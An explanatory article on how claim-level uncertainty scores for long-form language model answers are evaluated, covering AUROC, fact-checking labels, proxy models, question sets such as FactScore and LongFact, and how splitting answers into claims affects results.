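# How claim-level uncertainty estimates for long-form text are evaluated

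## What is being scored, and against what

When asked for a biography or an explanation, a large language model usually writes several sentences, and some of their claims may be false. Claim-level uncertainty estimation aims to find the false claims without looking anything up. It splits a long answer into short claims and gives each a number, which is higher when the claim is more likely to be wrong. A developer can then highlight the doubtful claims for the reader or delete them before sending the answer. The alternative is to give the whole answer one number, but Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) object in *MUCH* that the user can then lose a long, mostly sound text because of a single error.

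A claim is a short statement, taken from a longer answer, that someone can judge true or false by itself, such as "Marie Stopes died on October 20, 1958." An uncertainty method gives each claim a number, called its uncertainty score. To evaluate these scores, someone has to check each claim and give it a correctness label, either "correct" or "incorrect." Stopes, a British author, died on October 2, 1958, so the label should be "incorrect" and a useful method should give the claim a high score. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) report in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* that their method gave it 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1.

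In the notation of *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), an answer *y* is a set of claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and each claim *c*ᵢ has a confidence *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a label *z*ᵢ of 0 or 1. Uncertainty is one minus confidence, so a claim with confidence 0.8 has an uncertainty score of 0.2. Published work uses both directions. *IUQ* (2026), for instance, treats the score as a prediction that the claim is correct, while Fadeeva and colleagues treat it as a prediction that the claim is not factual. Either direction works, but anyone who combines code from two projects should check whether a higher score means more confidence or less in each, because a reversed score turns a good result into an equally bad one.

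### The steps of an evaluation

Fadeeva and colleagues, who ran a test in English, believed they were the first to study how well such methods work on single claims.

1. They asked GPT-4 to list the most famous people since 1900 and wrote 100 prompts, each requesting one person's biography.
2. Each model under study wrote its own biographies, up to 256 tokens long. (Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a language model reads and writes.) The researchers discarded a final sentence that broke off.
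3. GPT-4 divided each biography into claims, and a further prompt matched every claim to the words it came from. For one model, Vicuna 13b, about 5% of claims found no match and dropped out.
4. Each uncertainty method computed a score for every remaining claim.
5. FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, compared each claim with a stored copy of Wikipedia and marked it supported or not supported.
6. The researchers computed a metric from the two columns of data, the scores and the labels.

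The fourth and fifth steps start from the same list of claims but are otherwise independent. To keep the test from being circular, the uncertainty method can't use Wikipedia, and the fact-checker isn't given the uncertainty scores.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, took the same approach on a larger scale. They collected answers from five models to 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For every prompt, they drew one answer to be scored and ten more for comparison. Gemini-2.5-Flash divided the answers into claims and graded them against Wikipedia, and the team kept only the claims it had classed as objective. Gemini-2.5-Flash was also one of the five models, so it graded its own answers, which is a reason for caution when reading the results.

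Most methods used in the fourth step belong to one of three families. Token-probability methods use the probabilities the model assigned to a claim's words while generating them, and treat low probability as a sign of error. Agreement methods sample several more answers to the same prompt and measure how much they support the claim. Stated-confidence methods prompt the model to judge whether the claim is true or to state its confidence in it.

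Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which gave the Stopes claim its score of 0.819, is a token-probability method. The simplest such method multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a claim and subtracts the product from one, so two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.55. CCP refines this by ignoring alternative words that would change only the wording ("art" for "painting") or the kind of claim (a graduation year instead of a field of study).

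Researchers disagree somewhat over whether agreement methods belong in a claim-level test. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, exclude them because a fresh answer may not address the claim. Bouchard and colleagues did test them. Their simplest version averages the estimated probability that each of the ten extra answers entails the claim. It had the best score, or came within a hundredth of it, for every model on both sets of questions, so a claim's absence from the other answers seems to be informative.

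### AUROC as a count of pairs

The usual metric for the last step is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but there is an equivalent definition that needs no plot. Take every possible pair made of one incorrect claim and one correct claim. A pair is in the right order if the incorrect claim has the higher uncertainty score. AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, with a tie counting as half:

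$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{incorrect claims} \times \text{correct claims}}$$

Suppose that an answer contains six claims, two of them incorrect.

| Uncertainty score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness label | incorrect | correct | incorrect | correct | correct | correct |

Two incorrect claims and four correct ones make eight pairs. The incorrect claim at 0.9 is above all four correct claims, so its four pairs are in the right order. The incorrect claim at 0.4 is above the correct claims at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 but below the one at 0.6, so three of its four pairs are in the right order. AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, 7/8 = 0.875.

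An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is chance level, because random scores would put about half the pairs in the right order. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.875 if the top claim had a score of 0.61 instead of 0.9. It therefore doesn't measure whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of error, and papers often report other metrics for that alongside it. AUROC is also computed without choosing a score above which a claim counts as suspect, so 0.875 doesn't mean that the method judged 87.5% of the claims correctly.

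Real evaluations have many more pairs. In the test by Fadeeva and colleagues, Vicuna 13b's biographies yielded 3,617 claims. FactScore marked 78.2% of them as supported, which gives about 2,828 supported claims, 789 unsupported ones and 2.2 million pairs. CCP scored 0.66 on these pairs and the plain product of probabilities scored 0.60, so even the better method ranked roughly one pair in three in the wrong order. The best methods in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues scored between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and the questions.

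### Why every model needs new labels

Unlike a multiple-choice test, free text has no single answer key that works for every model, because models make different claims. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave four models the same 100 English prompts, Mistral 7b produced 3,824 claims, Vicuna 13b 3,617, GPT-3.5-turbo 3,875 and Jais 13b 1,407. FactScore labelled 71.1% of Mistral's claims and 89.4% of GPT-3.5-turbo's as supported. A label for a claim in Mistral's biography of Madonna can't be used to score GPT-3.5-turbo's biography of her unless both texts make that claim. Even the same model may make different claims if it is run again with some randomness. Labels can therefore be reused to compare uncertainty methods on the same text, but new text has to be labelled again.

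Labelling claims by hand is slow. Dentan and colleagues' annotators checked roughly 350 claims an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 36 hours to label the 12,723 English claims from those four models, and having two people check each claim would double the work. Biographies would probably take longer, because the annotators were checking very short answers, averaging 24.5 tokens, and each question came with a Wikipedia page already known to contain the answer. Bouchard and colleagues' comparison used 900 prompts and five models, with about 25 claims per answer. That makes about 112,000 claims before any exclusions, which would take more than 300 hours to label at the same rate. This is why an automatic fact-checker does most of the labelling in this field. Fadeeva and colleagues had people check only 100 of their English claims.

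### Scoring one model's text with another

An earlier way to avoid repeated labelling was to label one model's text once and compute the uncertainty scores with a different model, usually called a proxy. The proxy assigns a probability to each word of the finished text, given the words before it, as if it were writing the text itself. The labels stay valid because the text never changes. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales hand-labelled each sentence of 238 passages by OpenAI's GPT-3 and scored them using Meta's LLaMA, among other methods.

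Fadeeva and colleagues reject this practice because the text being scored differs greatly from what the proxy would have produced, which they say biases the evaluation. Their analysis of where token probabilities come from helps explain how. Suppose GPT-3 has written that an artist studied painting, and the proxy gives "painting" a low probability. The proxy may have given more probability to "sculpture", which bears on whether the claim is true. But it may equally have given more to the word "art", or to a date at that point in the sentence, and neither has anything to do with the facts. In either case, the proxy's probability doesn't measure GPT-3's own uncertainty. The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Where GPT-3 was confidently wrong and the proxy has better information, the proxy's low probability exposes an error that GPT-3's own probabilities would have missed.

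The criticism is a little unfair to *SelfCheckGPT*, which used the LLaMA proxy as only one baseline, alongside scores based on GPT-3's own probabilities and on extra samples of its output. The proxy did worse than both, which if anything supports the criticism.

A strong enough proxy model should assign a low probability to a fabricated statement whichever model wrote it, and *HalluEntity* (2025) gives this some support. The paper labels 18,785 entities in biographies generated by ChatGPT and computes five uncertainty scores with each of 17 language models. The best of the five scores reached an AUROC of 0.784 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 0.779 with the 70-billion-parameter version and 0.772 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A proxy can therefore detect errors well above chance. Oddly, though, the largest of these three models did little better than one less than a twentieth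 its size, and the scores cannot simply be measuring ChatGPT's uncertainty. A proxy test measures how well one model's probabilities expose another model's mistakes. This is useful when, for instance, a commercial service does not disclose its probabilities, but it is poor evidence about a method meant to run on the model that writes the answer.

Dentan and colleagues found a way to reuse labels without a proxy. They published 4,873 answers from four open models, with 20,751 labelled claims, and for every token they stored 24 of the generating model's logits, the raw values from which it computes its probabilities. Someone with a new token-probability method can apply it to the stored values and compare the results with the existing labels. An agreement method needs extra samples, but anyone can draw those from the same open models and keep the labels. The models are small, none above 8 billion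 parameters, and the answers are short, so a researcher testing a method on a newer model or a full page of text has to generate and label new answers.

### Reading a published figure

AUROC depends on the model that wrote the text and the questions it answered, though it is often quoted as a property of the scoring method alone. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, the best score based on entailment between a claim and the extra answers reached an AUROC of 0.794 on biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.724 on biographies by GPT-4o. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, it fell to 0.671 on the science and geography questions.

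AUROC depends on the correctness labels as well as the uncertainty scores. Fadeeva and colleagues computed it twice for a sample of Vicuna 13b's claims, once with human labels and once with FactScore's. With the uncertainty scores unchanged, CCP's AUROC was 0.78 on the human labels and 0.74 on FactScore's. The other four methods also did slightly better on the human labels. Only about a hundred claims were checked by hand, so gaps of this size could be partly luck, but one claim shows how a label affects the result. A biography stated that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was appointed director of the Max Planck Institute, and CCP gave the claim the highest possible uncertainty score, 1.0. FactScore marked it unsupported, which counts as incorrect, while the human annotators marked it true. AUROC compares each incorrect claim with each correct one, so, ties aside, CCP is right in every pair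 that includes this claim under FactScore's label and wrong in every such pair under the human label.

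## Choosing the questions: biographies, open topics and real user queries

A fact-checker must find evidence about a claim before it can label it, so the choice of questions determines which claims can be labeled reliably. The choice also affects how many false claims the models make and what kinds.

Published comparisons mostly use requests for biographies, prompts on a wide range of topics, or questions about things that came up in real conversations with chatbots. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested uncertainty methods on one well-known dataset of each kind.

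| | FactScore people | LongFact | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 500 people | 2,280 prompts | 7,917 entities |
| Origin | Wikipedia, with people of varying popularity | 38 topics chosen by hand | one million conversations between users and chatbots |
| Subject matter | biographies only | arts, chemistry, historical events and others | whatever users brought up |
| Evidence for checking | one Wikipedia article per person | web search, in the original design | Wikipedia and web search; some entities have no article |

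FactScore is the name of both a list of people used as biography subjects and the fact-checker released with it. A typical prompt, as worded in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024), is "Tell me a paragraph bio of Billy Snedden". Snedden was an Australian politician who led the Liberal Party in the 1970s, and the list mixes lesser-known people like him with household names. Fadeeva and colleagues chose the subjects of their 100 biographies from a list of the most famous people since 1900.

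LongFact prompts read more like ordinary requests for an explanation, such as "Can you provide an overview of the International Monetary Fund?" The size in the table comes from *IUQ*. Zhang and colleagues count exactly half as many questions, 1,140 on 38 topics, so two papers that report using LongFact may have used different prompts.

Of the three, WildHallucinations comes closest to what people ask chatbots. It is also the hardest to check, because its entities come from conversations rather than an encyclopedia.

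### How Wikipedia coverage selects the questions

Every person in FactScore has a Wikipedia article, and researchers who use other questions often limit them to topics that have one too. *IUQ* hand-picked 50 of the 2,280 LongFact prompts, about 2%, from those with a dedicated article, including prompts on the Watts riots and the Kepler space telescope. The LongFact paper had proposed checking claims through Google searches. *IUQ* used Wikipedia instead for consistency and reproducibility, and a saved article does stay the same while search results change. Requiring a dedicated article also excluded questions that cut across several articles.

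Bouchard and colleagues went further with their science and geography questions. For each of four categories, such as mountains, their program downloads the English Wikipedia article on every candidate in a list and keeps the 100 candidates with the longest articles, so that the fact-checker has enough text to work with. They acknowledge that this favours well-documented topics, and that the results may not carry over to obscure ones, where they expect more false claims and a greater need for uncertainty scores.

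Jiang and colleagues used a milder filter. They adapted PopQA, a set of short factual questions, by requesting a paragraph of facts about each question's subject. They then removed subjects whose Wikipedia page was missing or shorter than 1,500 characters, roughly 250 words. A short page leaves out many true facts, and a fact-checker that relies on it may mark those facts as incorrect. If filtering is necessary, a minimum length seems a better compromise than taking the 100 longest articles, because it removes the worst cases while keeping most of the range of popularity instead of only the most popular subjects.

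Refusals remove questions too. *IUQ* drew five answers to each of its 50 prompts per set, so each set should have 250 answers. For GPT-4o, it has all 250 on LongFact but only 235 on the biographies, probably because it excludes answers in which the model declines to respond. If so, the people GPT-4o knew least about are underrepresented in the results. A model that never declines would face a harder test on the same list, so published comparisons should report the number of refusals for each model.

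### Fewer errors, and different ones

A subject with a long Wikipedia article probably also appears often in the text that language models learn from, so models should make fewer mistakes about it. This is an inference, since Bouchard and colleagues ranked subjects by article length and did not measure how often each one appears in training data. Several results are relevant to this inference, but none isolates the effect of popularity.

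Brier scores reported by Zhang and colleagues can be used to estimate the share of incorrect claims in each of the three sets. One of their methods computes a claim's confidence only from extra answers that support or contradict it, ignoring those that don't mention it. Contradictions seem to be uncommon, so most claims get a confidence near 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a claim's confidence and its label, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. If every confidence were exactly 1, the squared difference would be 0 for correct claims and 1 for incorrect ones, so the score would equal the share of incorrect claims. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method's Brier score was 0.37 to 0.42 on the biographies, 0.12 to 0.14 on LongFact and 0.21 to 0.26 on WildHallucinations. Errors were thus roughly three times as common in the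 biographies as in the LongFact answers. The difference in subject matter could explain this gap, but the fact-checking procedure can't, because all three sets went through the same one, with evidence from Wikipedia and Google Search.

*IUQ* reports a related difference between the FactScore biographies and LongFact. It turns each claim into short questions, puts them to the model in a separate session and measures how far the new answers contradict the original text. On a scale where 1 means no contradiction, Mistral Small scored 0.679 on the biographies and 0.911 on LongFact, and GPT-4o scored 0.927 and 0.974. *IUQ* suggests that this may be because FactScore contains mainly lesser-known people and LongFact popular topics. A high score doesn't mean the claims are correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake in both sessions.

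Comparing only biographies comes closer to isolating the effect of popularity. When Fadeeva and colleagues asked Mistral 7b about very famous people, FactScore marked 28.9% of the model's claims as unsupported. Zhang and colleagues asked about a mixture of famous and obscure people, and the estimate for a Mistral model of the same size in their study is about 42%. The two studies used different fact-checkers and perhaps different versions of the model, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction fits the inference that popularity affects the error rate.

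Long reference articles don't guarantee a low share of claims labelled incorrect. In Bouchard and colleagues' results, averaged over five models, Gemini-2.5-Flash graded 71.6% of claims as correct in the biographies and 70.9% in the science and geography answers, even though the articles for the latter were long. One possible reason is that the science answers went into more detail, with about 28 claims each against 23 in the biographies. Another is the grading instruction, which counts a true fact as incorrect if the article omits it. Even a long article omits most of the true facts about a chemical element. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

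The kind of error probably also changes with the person's popularity. In a case study in *IUQ*, Llama 3.3 wrote a biography of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer who is one of the people in FactScore. It described him as an Irish architect with a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 claims were false. Three of the model's five answers supported the claim that he was an architect, so an agreement method gave it a confidence of 0.6. Only one answer supported the name of the firm, which got 0.2. A model is unlikely to invent a whole career for someone as famous as Madonna, and its mistakes about her are more likely to be a single wrong date among true statements.

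This matters for AUROC, which usually compares incorrect claims with correct ones from the whole set. With a mixed list of people, many pairs put a false claim about someone obscure beside a true claim about someone famous. A method can rank such pairs correctly just by detecting which people the model has little information about. Results from Bouchard and colleagues suggest that this helps on biographies. They correlated the average confidence score in each answer with the share of the answer's claims graded correct. For the entailment-based method, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.73 on the biographies, depending on the model, but only between 0.09 and 0.50 on the science and geography questions. The method's greater ability to separate accurate answers from inaccurate ones on biographies probably explains some of its higher AUROC there, though they did not test this.

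When questions are easy, label errors make up a larger share of the claims marked incorrect. Suppose a fact-checker finds every false claim but also marks 3% of true claims as incorrect. If 400 of 1,000 claims are false, it wrongly marks 18 true claims, about 4% of the claims it marks incorrect. If only 100 are false, it wrongly marks 27, or 21% of the claims it marks incorrect. AUROC on the easier set therefore depends noticeably on how a method scores the wrongly marked claims.

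### Whether methods keep their order

Uncertainty methods keep some of their ranking across question sets, which limits how much the choice of questions matters for comparing them. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods on three small models and three question sets. A simple agreement score, the share of extra answers that support a claim, came first in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was Llama 3 8B on WildHallucinations, where showing the model a claim in context and taking the probability it gave to the answer "True" scored higher, with an AUROC of 0.835 against 0.820 for agreement.

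The order is less stable in larger models. For four of these, Zhang and colleagues compared two methods: agreement, and stated confidence, in which the model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 10. Each cell below gives the AUROC for agreement, followed by the AUROC for stated confidence.

| Model | FactScore people | LongFact | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.825 / 0.732 | 0.737 / 0.742 | 0.783 / 0.812 |
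| Mistral 8x7B | 0.798 / 0.708 | 0.763 / 0.726 | 0.778 / 0.729 |
| Qwen2 57B | 0.823 / 0.693 | 0.783 / 0.713 | 0.817 / 0.772 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.834 / 0.716 | 0.766 / 0.771 | 0.777 / 0.792 |

On the biographies alone, agreement looks better than stated confidence by at least 0.09. But stated confidence is ahead on WildHallucinations for both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. It also leads for these two models on LongFact, but by only 0.005, which could easily be chance. Across all seven models in the study, agreement's average lead falls from 0.13 on biographies to 0.07 on LongFact and 0.05 on WildHallucinations.

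The gap also narrows in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, but it does not reverse. Their entailment method led stated confidence by an average of 0.13 on biographies and 0.07 on the science and geography questions. Agreement methods therefore had a larger lead on biographies than on other questions in both studies, which used different models and different ways of eliciting confidence. The signal about whole answers may explain this. When a model has little information about a person, its extra answers tend to differ from one another, so many claims get a low score at once.

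One refinement of the agreement score shows more clearly that an advantage can depend on the questions. Jiang and colleagues build a network that links each claim to every answer supporting it, then compute each claim's closeness centrality, which is higher when the claim is only a few links away from everything else in the network. With five answers per prompt, closeness improved on the simple agreement score by 0.031 to 0.057 on the FactScore people and by 0.034 to 0.042 on PopQA, depending on the model. On Natural Questions, a collection of real questions that people typed into Google, it made almost no difference, with results ranging from a loss of 0.008 to a gain of 0.003.

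Other studies found similar results. In *IUQ*, closeness did slightly better than the agreement score on biographies (an average of 0.841 against 0.833) and slightly worse on LongFact (0.714 against 0.723). Bouchard and colleagues compared closeness with PageRank, another measure of a claim's importance in the network. On biographies, closeness did better for all five models, by up to 0.06. On the science and geography questions, PageRank matched closeness or did better by up to 0.02.

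Jiang and colleagues also tried adding the model's stated confidence to the agreement score, to break ties between claims. With five answers, this raised AUROC for every model on both the FactScore people and PopQA, but on Natural Questions it lowered GPT-4's AUROC from 0.731 to 0.596. Stated confidence alone scored 0.452 there, which is worse than chance. Two problems may explain why this differs from the result of Zhang and colleagues, for whom stated confidence caught up outside biographies. First, Jiang and colleagues warn that their fact-checker marked more true claims as false on Natural Questions than on the other sets, which penalizes a method that correctly gives those claims high confidence. Second, their published confidence prompt describes the information as being about a person. If they kept that wording for general questions, it may have made the models' stated confidence less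 reliable, so a prompt written for biographies needs checking before it is used on another set.

*IUQ* found that claim-conditioned probability (CCP) ranked first among three token-probability methods on biographies but last on LongFact. On biographies it averaged 0.651, ahead of a method based on the point in the claim where the model was least certain of the next word (0.638) and of perplexity, which averages over the probabilities of a claim's words (0.620). On LongFact all three were close to chance, with CCP at 0.533 and perplexity at 0.552. CCP beat perplexity for all five models on biographies and still did so for two of them on LongFact, so the change in ranking is less well supported than the drop in all three scores. Because all three methods score about 0.54 on LongFact, it is little use for deciding which of them is best.

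The method that *IUQ* proposes came first on average on both sets, so its lead doesn't depend on one kind of question. But each set has only 50 prompts, which makes the results less certain than the number of claims suggests. For GPT-4o on biographies, *IUQ* reports a correlation of 0.378 between its scores and the labels, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.402. That interval treats all 4,759 claims as independent. However, claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together, as Rory Byrne's biography shows, and each person contributed up to five answers. If the 50 people were the only independent observations, the interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.59. The correct width is somewhere between the two. Asking about more people would narrow the interval far more than collecting longer answers about the same 50.

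### Which set to use

Biographies remain a sensible starting point. Each person has an obvious reference article, the models make plenty of mistakes, and many published results use the same people. But biographies are only one kind of writing, and a method can score better on them by detecting that a person is obscure. They are a poor basis for choosing between agreement and stated confidence to estimate uncertainty in a large model that will answer general questions.

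LongFact is suited to evaluating a system that mostly explains well-known subjects. False claims are rarer than in biographies, so at the shares estimated above, an evaluation has to label about three times as many claims to find the same number of false ones. Keeping only prompts with Wikipedia articles makes the labels easier to reproduce, but it pushes the test further towards subjects that models already handle well.

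WildHallucinations is the closest match for a product that takes questions from the public, and its estimated share of incorrect claims is high enough to give a useful number of them. However, checking these claims requires searching the web, and an evaluator should save the retrieved pages because nobody can reproduce the labels without them. Tasks whose answers a program can compute don't require a web search, but they resemble users' questions even less than biographies do.

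A poor choice of questions often shows in the results. If the fact-checker labels very few claims as incorrect, a few label errors can change every AUROC, so the paper should report the number of incorrect claims as well as the total. If it labels many claims about famous subjects as incorrect, the likely cause is true facts missing from the reference page, and someone should read a sample of those claims before computing anything. An AUROC below 0.5 for stated confidence, as on Natural Questions, is a reason to inspect both the labels and the prompt. Results from a single set of questions can't show whether a ranking of methods holds only for biographies. Running the leading methods on a second set of a different kind will show this, provided that the paper reports the two sets separately.

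## Dividing answers into claims

Each claim gets its own correctness label, so the share of incorrect claims in an answer can depend on how the answer is divided. Suppose a biography of Madonna contains the sentence "She was born in Bay City, Michigan, in 1959 and moved to New York in 1978." The year of birth should be 1958, and the rest is true. Evaluators divide such a sentence in three main ways.

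| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| A language model writes standalone claims | "Madonna was born in Bay City, Michigan." "Madonna was born in 1959." "Madonna moved to New York in 1978." |
| A person marks the wrong words | "1959" is marked, the rest is not |
| A fixed rule cuts the text | She was born / in Bay City / , Michigan / , in 1959 / and moved / to New York / in 1978. |

**Rewriting by a language model** gives claims that a fact-checker can look up without seeing the answer. It is cheap enough for an evaluation. Fadeeva and colleagues spent $40 on splitting and matching the English text of all four models, about a third of a cent per claim. The cost matters more in a live product, because the splitter has to write out the content of every answer again. The results are also hard to repeat. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran FactScore's splitting prompt on a cheaper OpenAI model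 than the original one in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They got 33.0 claims per ChatGPT biography instead of the published 37.0, and 52.2% of the claims were supported instead of 60.4%.

**Human annotators** can mark errors in the original text without rewording it, which shows exactly where each error is. This is slow, and the annotators have to agree on where each error starts and ends. In an example from Dentan and colleagues, a model wrote a wrong price as four tokens, "$", "1", "," and "699". The dollar sign and the comma could also appear in the right answer, so the choice to mark them is arbitrary. Marking only the errors also leaves the correct text undivided, but computing AUROC requires correct units to compare with the incorrect ones.

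**The fixed rule** in the table is the one Dentan and colleagues wrote for their MUCH dataset. It starts a new piece at every punctuation mark or stopword (a common word such as "in", "and" or "to"), but several in a row start only one piece. A full stop stays with the word before it, and the next word starts a new piece. A program then assigns each of the model's tokens to a piece according to the token's position in the text. The same text always gives the same pieces. Dividing the whole dataset took 6 seconds, or 0.2% of the time the models needed to generate it. The rule covers English, French, Spanish and German.

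The disadvantage is that a piece such as "to New York" isn't a statement. Dentan and colleagues' labellers could still judge such pieces because they saw the question and the full answer. CCP uses a second model to compare the meaning of alternative words, so the team also had to supply the eight tokens on either side of each word. An agreement method would be harder to apply, because it makes little sense to ask whether another answer supports "in 1978".

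### How the size of a claim changes its label

A claim with one wrong detail is usually labelled incorrect as a whole. The share of the Madonna sentence labelled incorrect is therefore 100% as a single claim, 33% when split into three standalone claims and 14% when split into seven pieces. If each detail independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a claim with five details is incorrect 41% of the time. The MUCH labels show the same effect in real answers. At least one piece is wrong in 60.4% of the answers, but on average only about half of the pieces in those answers are wrong, so about 30% of all pieces are incorrect.

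Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) argue in *TriQua* that a wrong year shouldn't invalidate an otherwise correct statement. Their system stores a core statement, such as France having a population of 64.5 million, and attaches the year and any exclusions as separate qualifiers. The fact-checker receives the statement and its qualifiers together but can mark a single part as wrong. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, the system's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.090 for VeriScore, which keeps the qualifiers inside the claim, and 0.085 for RefChecker, which splits everything into three-part statements. These gains are small, and they are for whole-biography scores, in which wrong labels on individual claims can cancel out.

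Very small claims cause a different problem by making results look better. Adding "Madonna was born" and "Madonna moved" to the three standalone claims lowers the share of incorrect claims from 33% to 20%, although the text is no more accurate. It probably raises AUROC as well, because a model is rarely uncertain about such claims, so they are easy to rank below the false one in uncertainty. Dividing claims also has no natural stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) show that a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags could be divided down to "California exists".

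Splitting can also repeat a detail. If a sentence says that Ronaldo won two trophies with the football club Corinthians, Liu and colleagues' system may extract the detail about his club twice, once with each trophy. The researchers count such repeats once. Otherwise, an error about the club would count as two incorrect claims.

### Claims that lose their context

A fact-checker can't verify the claim "She was born in 1959" unless the splitter replaces the pronoun with a name. Such changes can have a large effect on labels. *DnDScore* (2024) first divides text into 43.48 claims per paragraph, of which FactScore labels 33.00% as supported on average. Rewriting the same claims so that each makes sense alone raises the score by almost 13%, without changing the number of claims.

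Missing context can be harder to spot than an unresolved pronoun. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but it leaves out the topic of electric vehicles, so a fact-checker who finds that he opposes healthcare regulation might label it false. Conversely, a claim that "the court" secured Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks vague, but it can only refer to the US Supreme Court.

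One way to test whether a claim includes enough context is to check whether adding more would change a fact-checker's verdict. A language model writes the fullest version of each claim, and a fact-checker searches for evidence on both versions. The original claim fails if the added context would change the verdict, or if the evidence found for the original doesn't support the fuller version. The evaluation also checks whether each claim follows from the source text and how many of the text's verifiable details the claims cover.

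The pair used these tests on their own extraction system, Claimify, and three earlier ones. Claimify takes one sentence at a time with some surrounding text. After removing unverifiable content, it looks for ambiguity, such as an unclear "they" or a sentence with two possible readings. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify extracts nothing from that sentence. With GPT-4o, this happened for 3.2% of sentences. It then splits the remaining sentences into claims and adds missing context in brackets. The tests used 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. The context results below use Google Search.

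| System | Claims tested for support | Follow from the source | Verifiable details covered | Pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore is accurate but misses almost half of the details, so an evaluation based on it would leave many errors unlabelled. DnD covers the most details, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the text. If such a claim is false, the error comes from the splitter rather than the model that wrote the text. Claimify has the best balance of accuracy and coverage. Most of these judgments were made by GPT-4o. The researchers checked small samples by hand, and on whether a claim followed from the text, they agreed with GPT-4o for 75 of 80 claims.

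The four systems differ little in how often adding context to a claim changes its verdict. The fuller wording changed the verdict for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 13.0% of DnD's, with the other two systems in between. These figures are sums of the relevant categories in the published results. Some of the changes may come from the search engine returning different pages. Even so, better extraction seems to remove only a small part of the missing-context problem.

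### How much the division moves factuality scores

Wanner and colleagues measured how the method of dividing text into claims affects FactScore. They took existing biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and divided the same text in seven ways. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FactScore from 24.1% to 35.3%.

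Most of that range comes from one method, which extracts phrases with a grammar parser and has a language model turn them into sentences. Only 86% of its claims were supported by the sentence they came from. For instance, it turned the phrase "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". GPT-4 scored highest under the other six methods but third under this one, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B.

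Without the parser-based method, the averages range only from 33.0% to 35.3%. The coarsest and finest divisions both scored 33.0%, although the finest produced more than twice as many claims. Finer splitting therefore doesn't always lower the share of incorrect claims, presumably because it increases the number of false claims as well as true ones. FactScore's length penalty complicates the comparison because it lowers the scores of texts with few claims, which puts coarse divisions at a disadvantage.

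A stable average doesn't guarantee a stable AUROC. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tests this more directly by scoring uncertainty both for whole lines and for the small facts, or atoms, within them. It reports that uncertainty doesn't rank lines and atoms equally well, and that it only weakly separates correct atoms from incorrect ones. So an AUROC for small claims shouldn't be compared with one for lines or sentences.

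### Matching claims back to the generated words

Token-probability methods need the probabilities of the words the model wrote, but a rewritten claim contains different words. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore give a language model the claim and the original sentence, and ask it to list, in order, the words in the sentence that help derive the claim. For "Madonna was born in 1959", a good reply would be "born, in, 1959", since "Madonna" doesn't occur in the sentence. The program finds these words in the answer, scores each one and multiplies the scores.

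CCP also relies on this match when it compares alternatives for a word, because it uses the earlier words matched to the same claim as context. Using the whole sentence up to that point instead lowered its AUROC on Vicuna 13b's biographies from 0.66 to 0.59. A poor match can therefore worsen CCP's estimates even if no claim is lost.

About 5% of Vicuna 13b's claims went unmatched and were lost because the matching model output a refusal or listed words that weren't in the text. Dentan and colleagues cite this figure as the method's failure rate, but Fadeeva and colleagues give it only as an example for Vicuna 13b.

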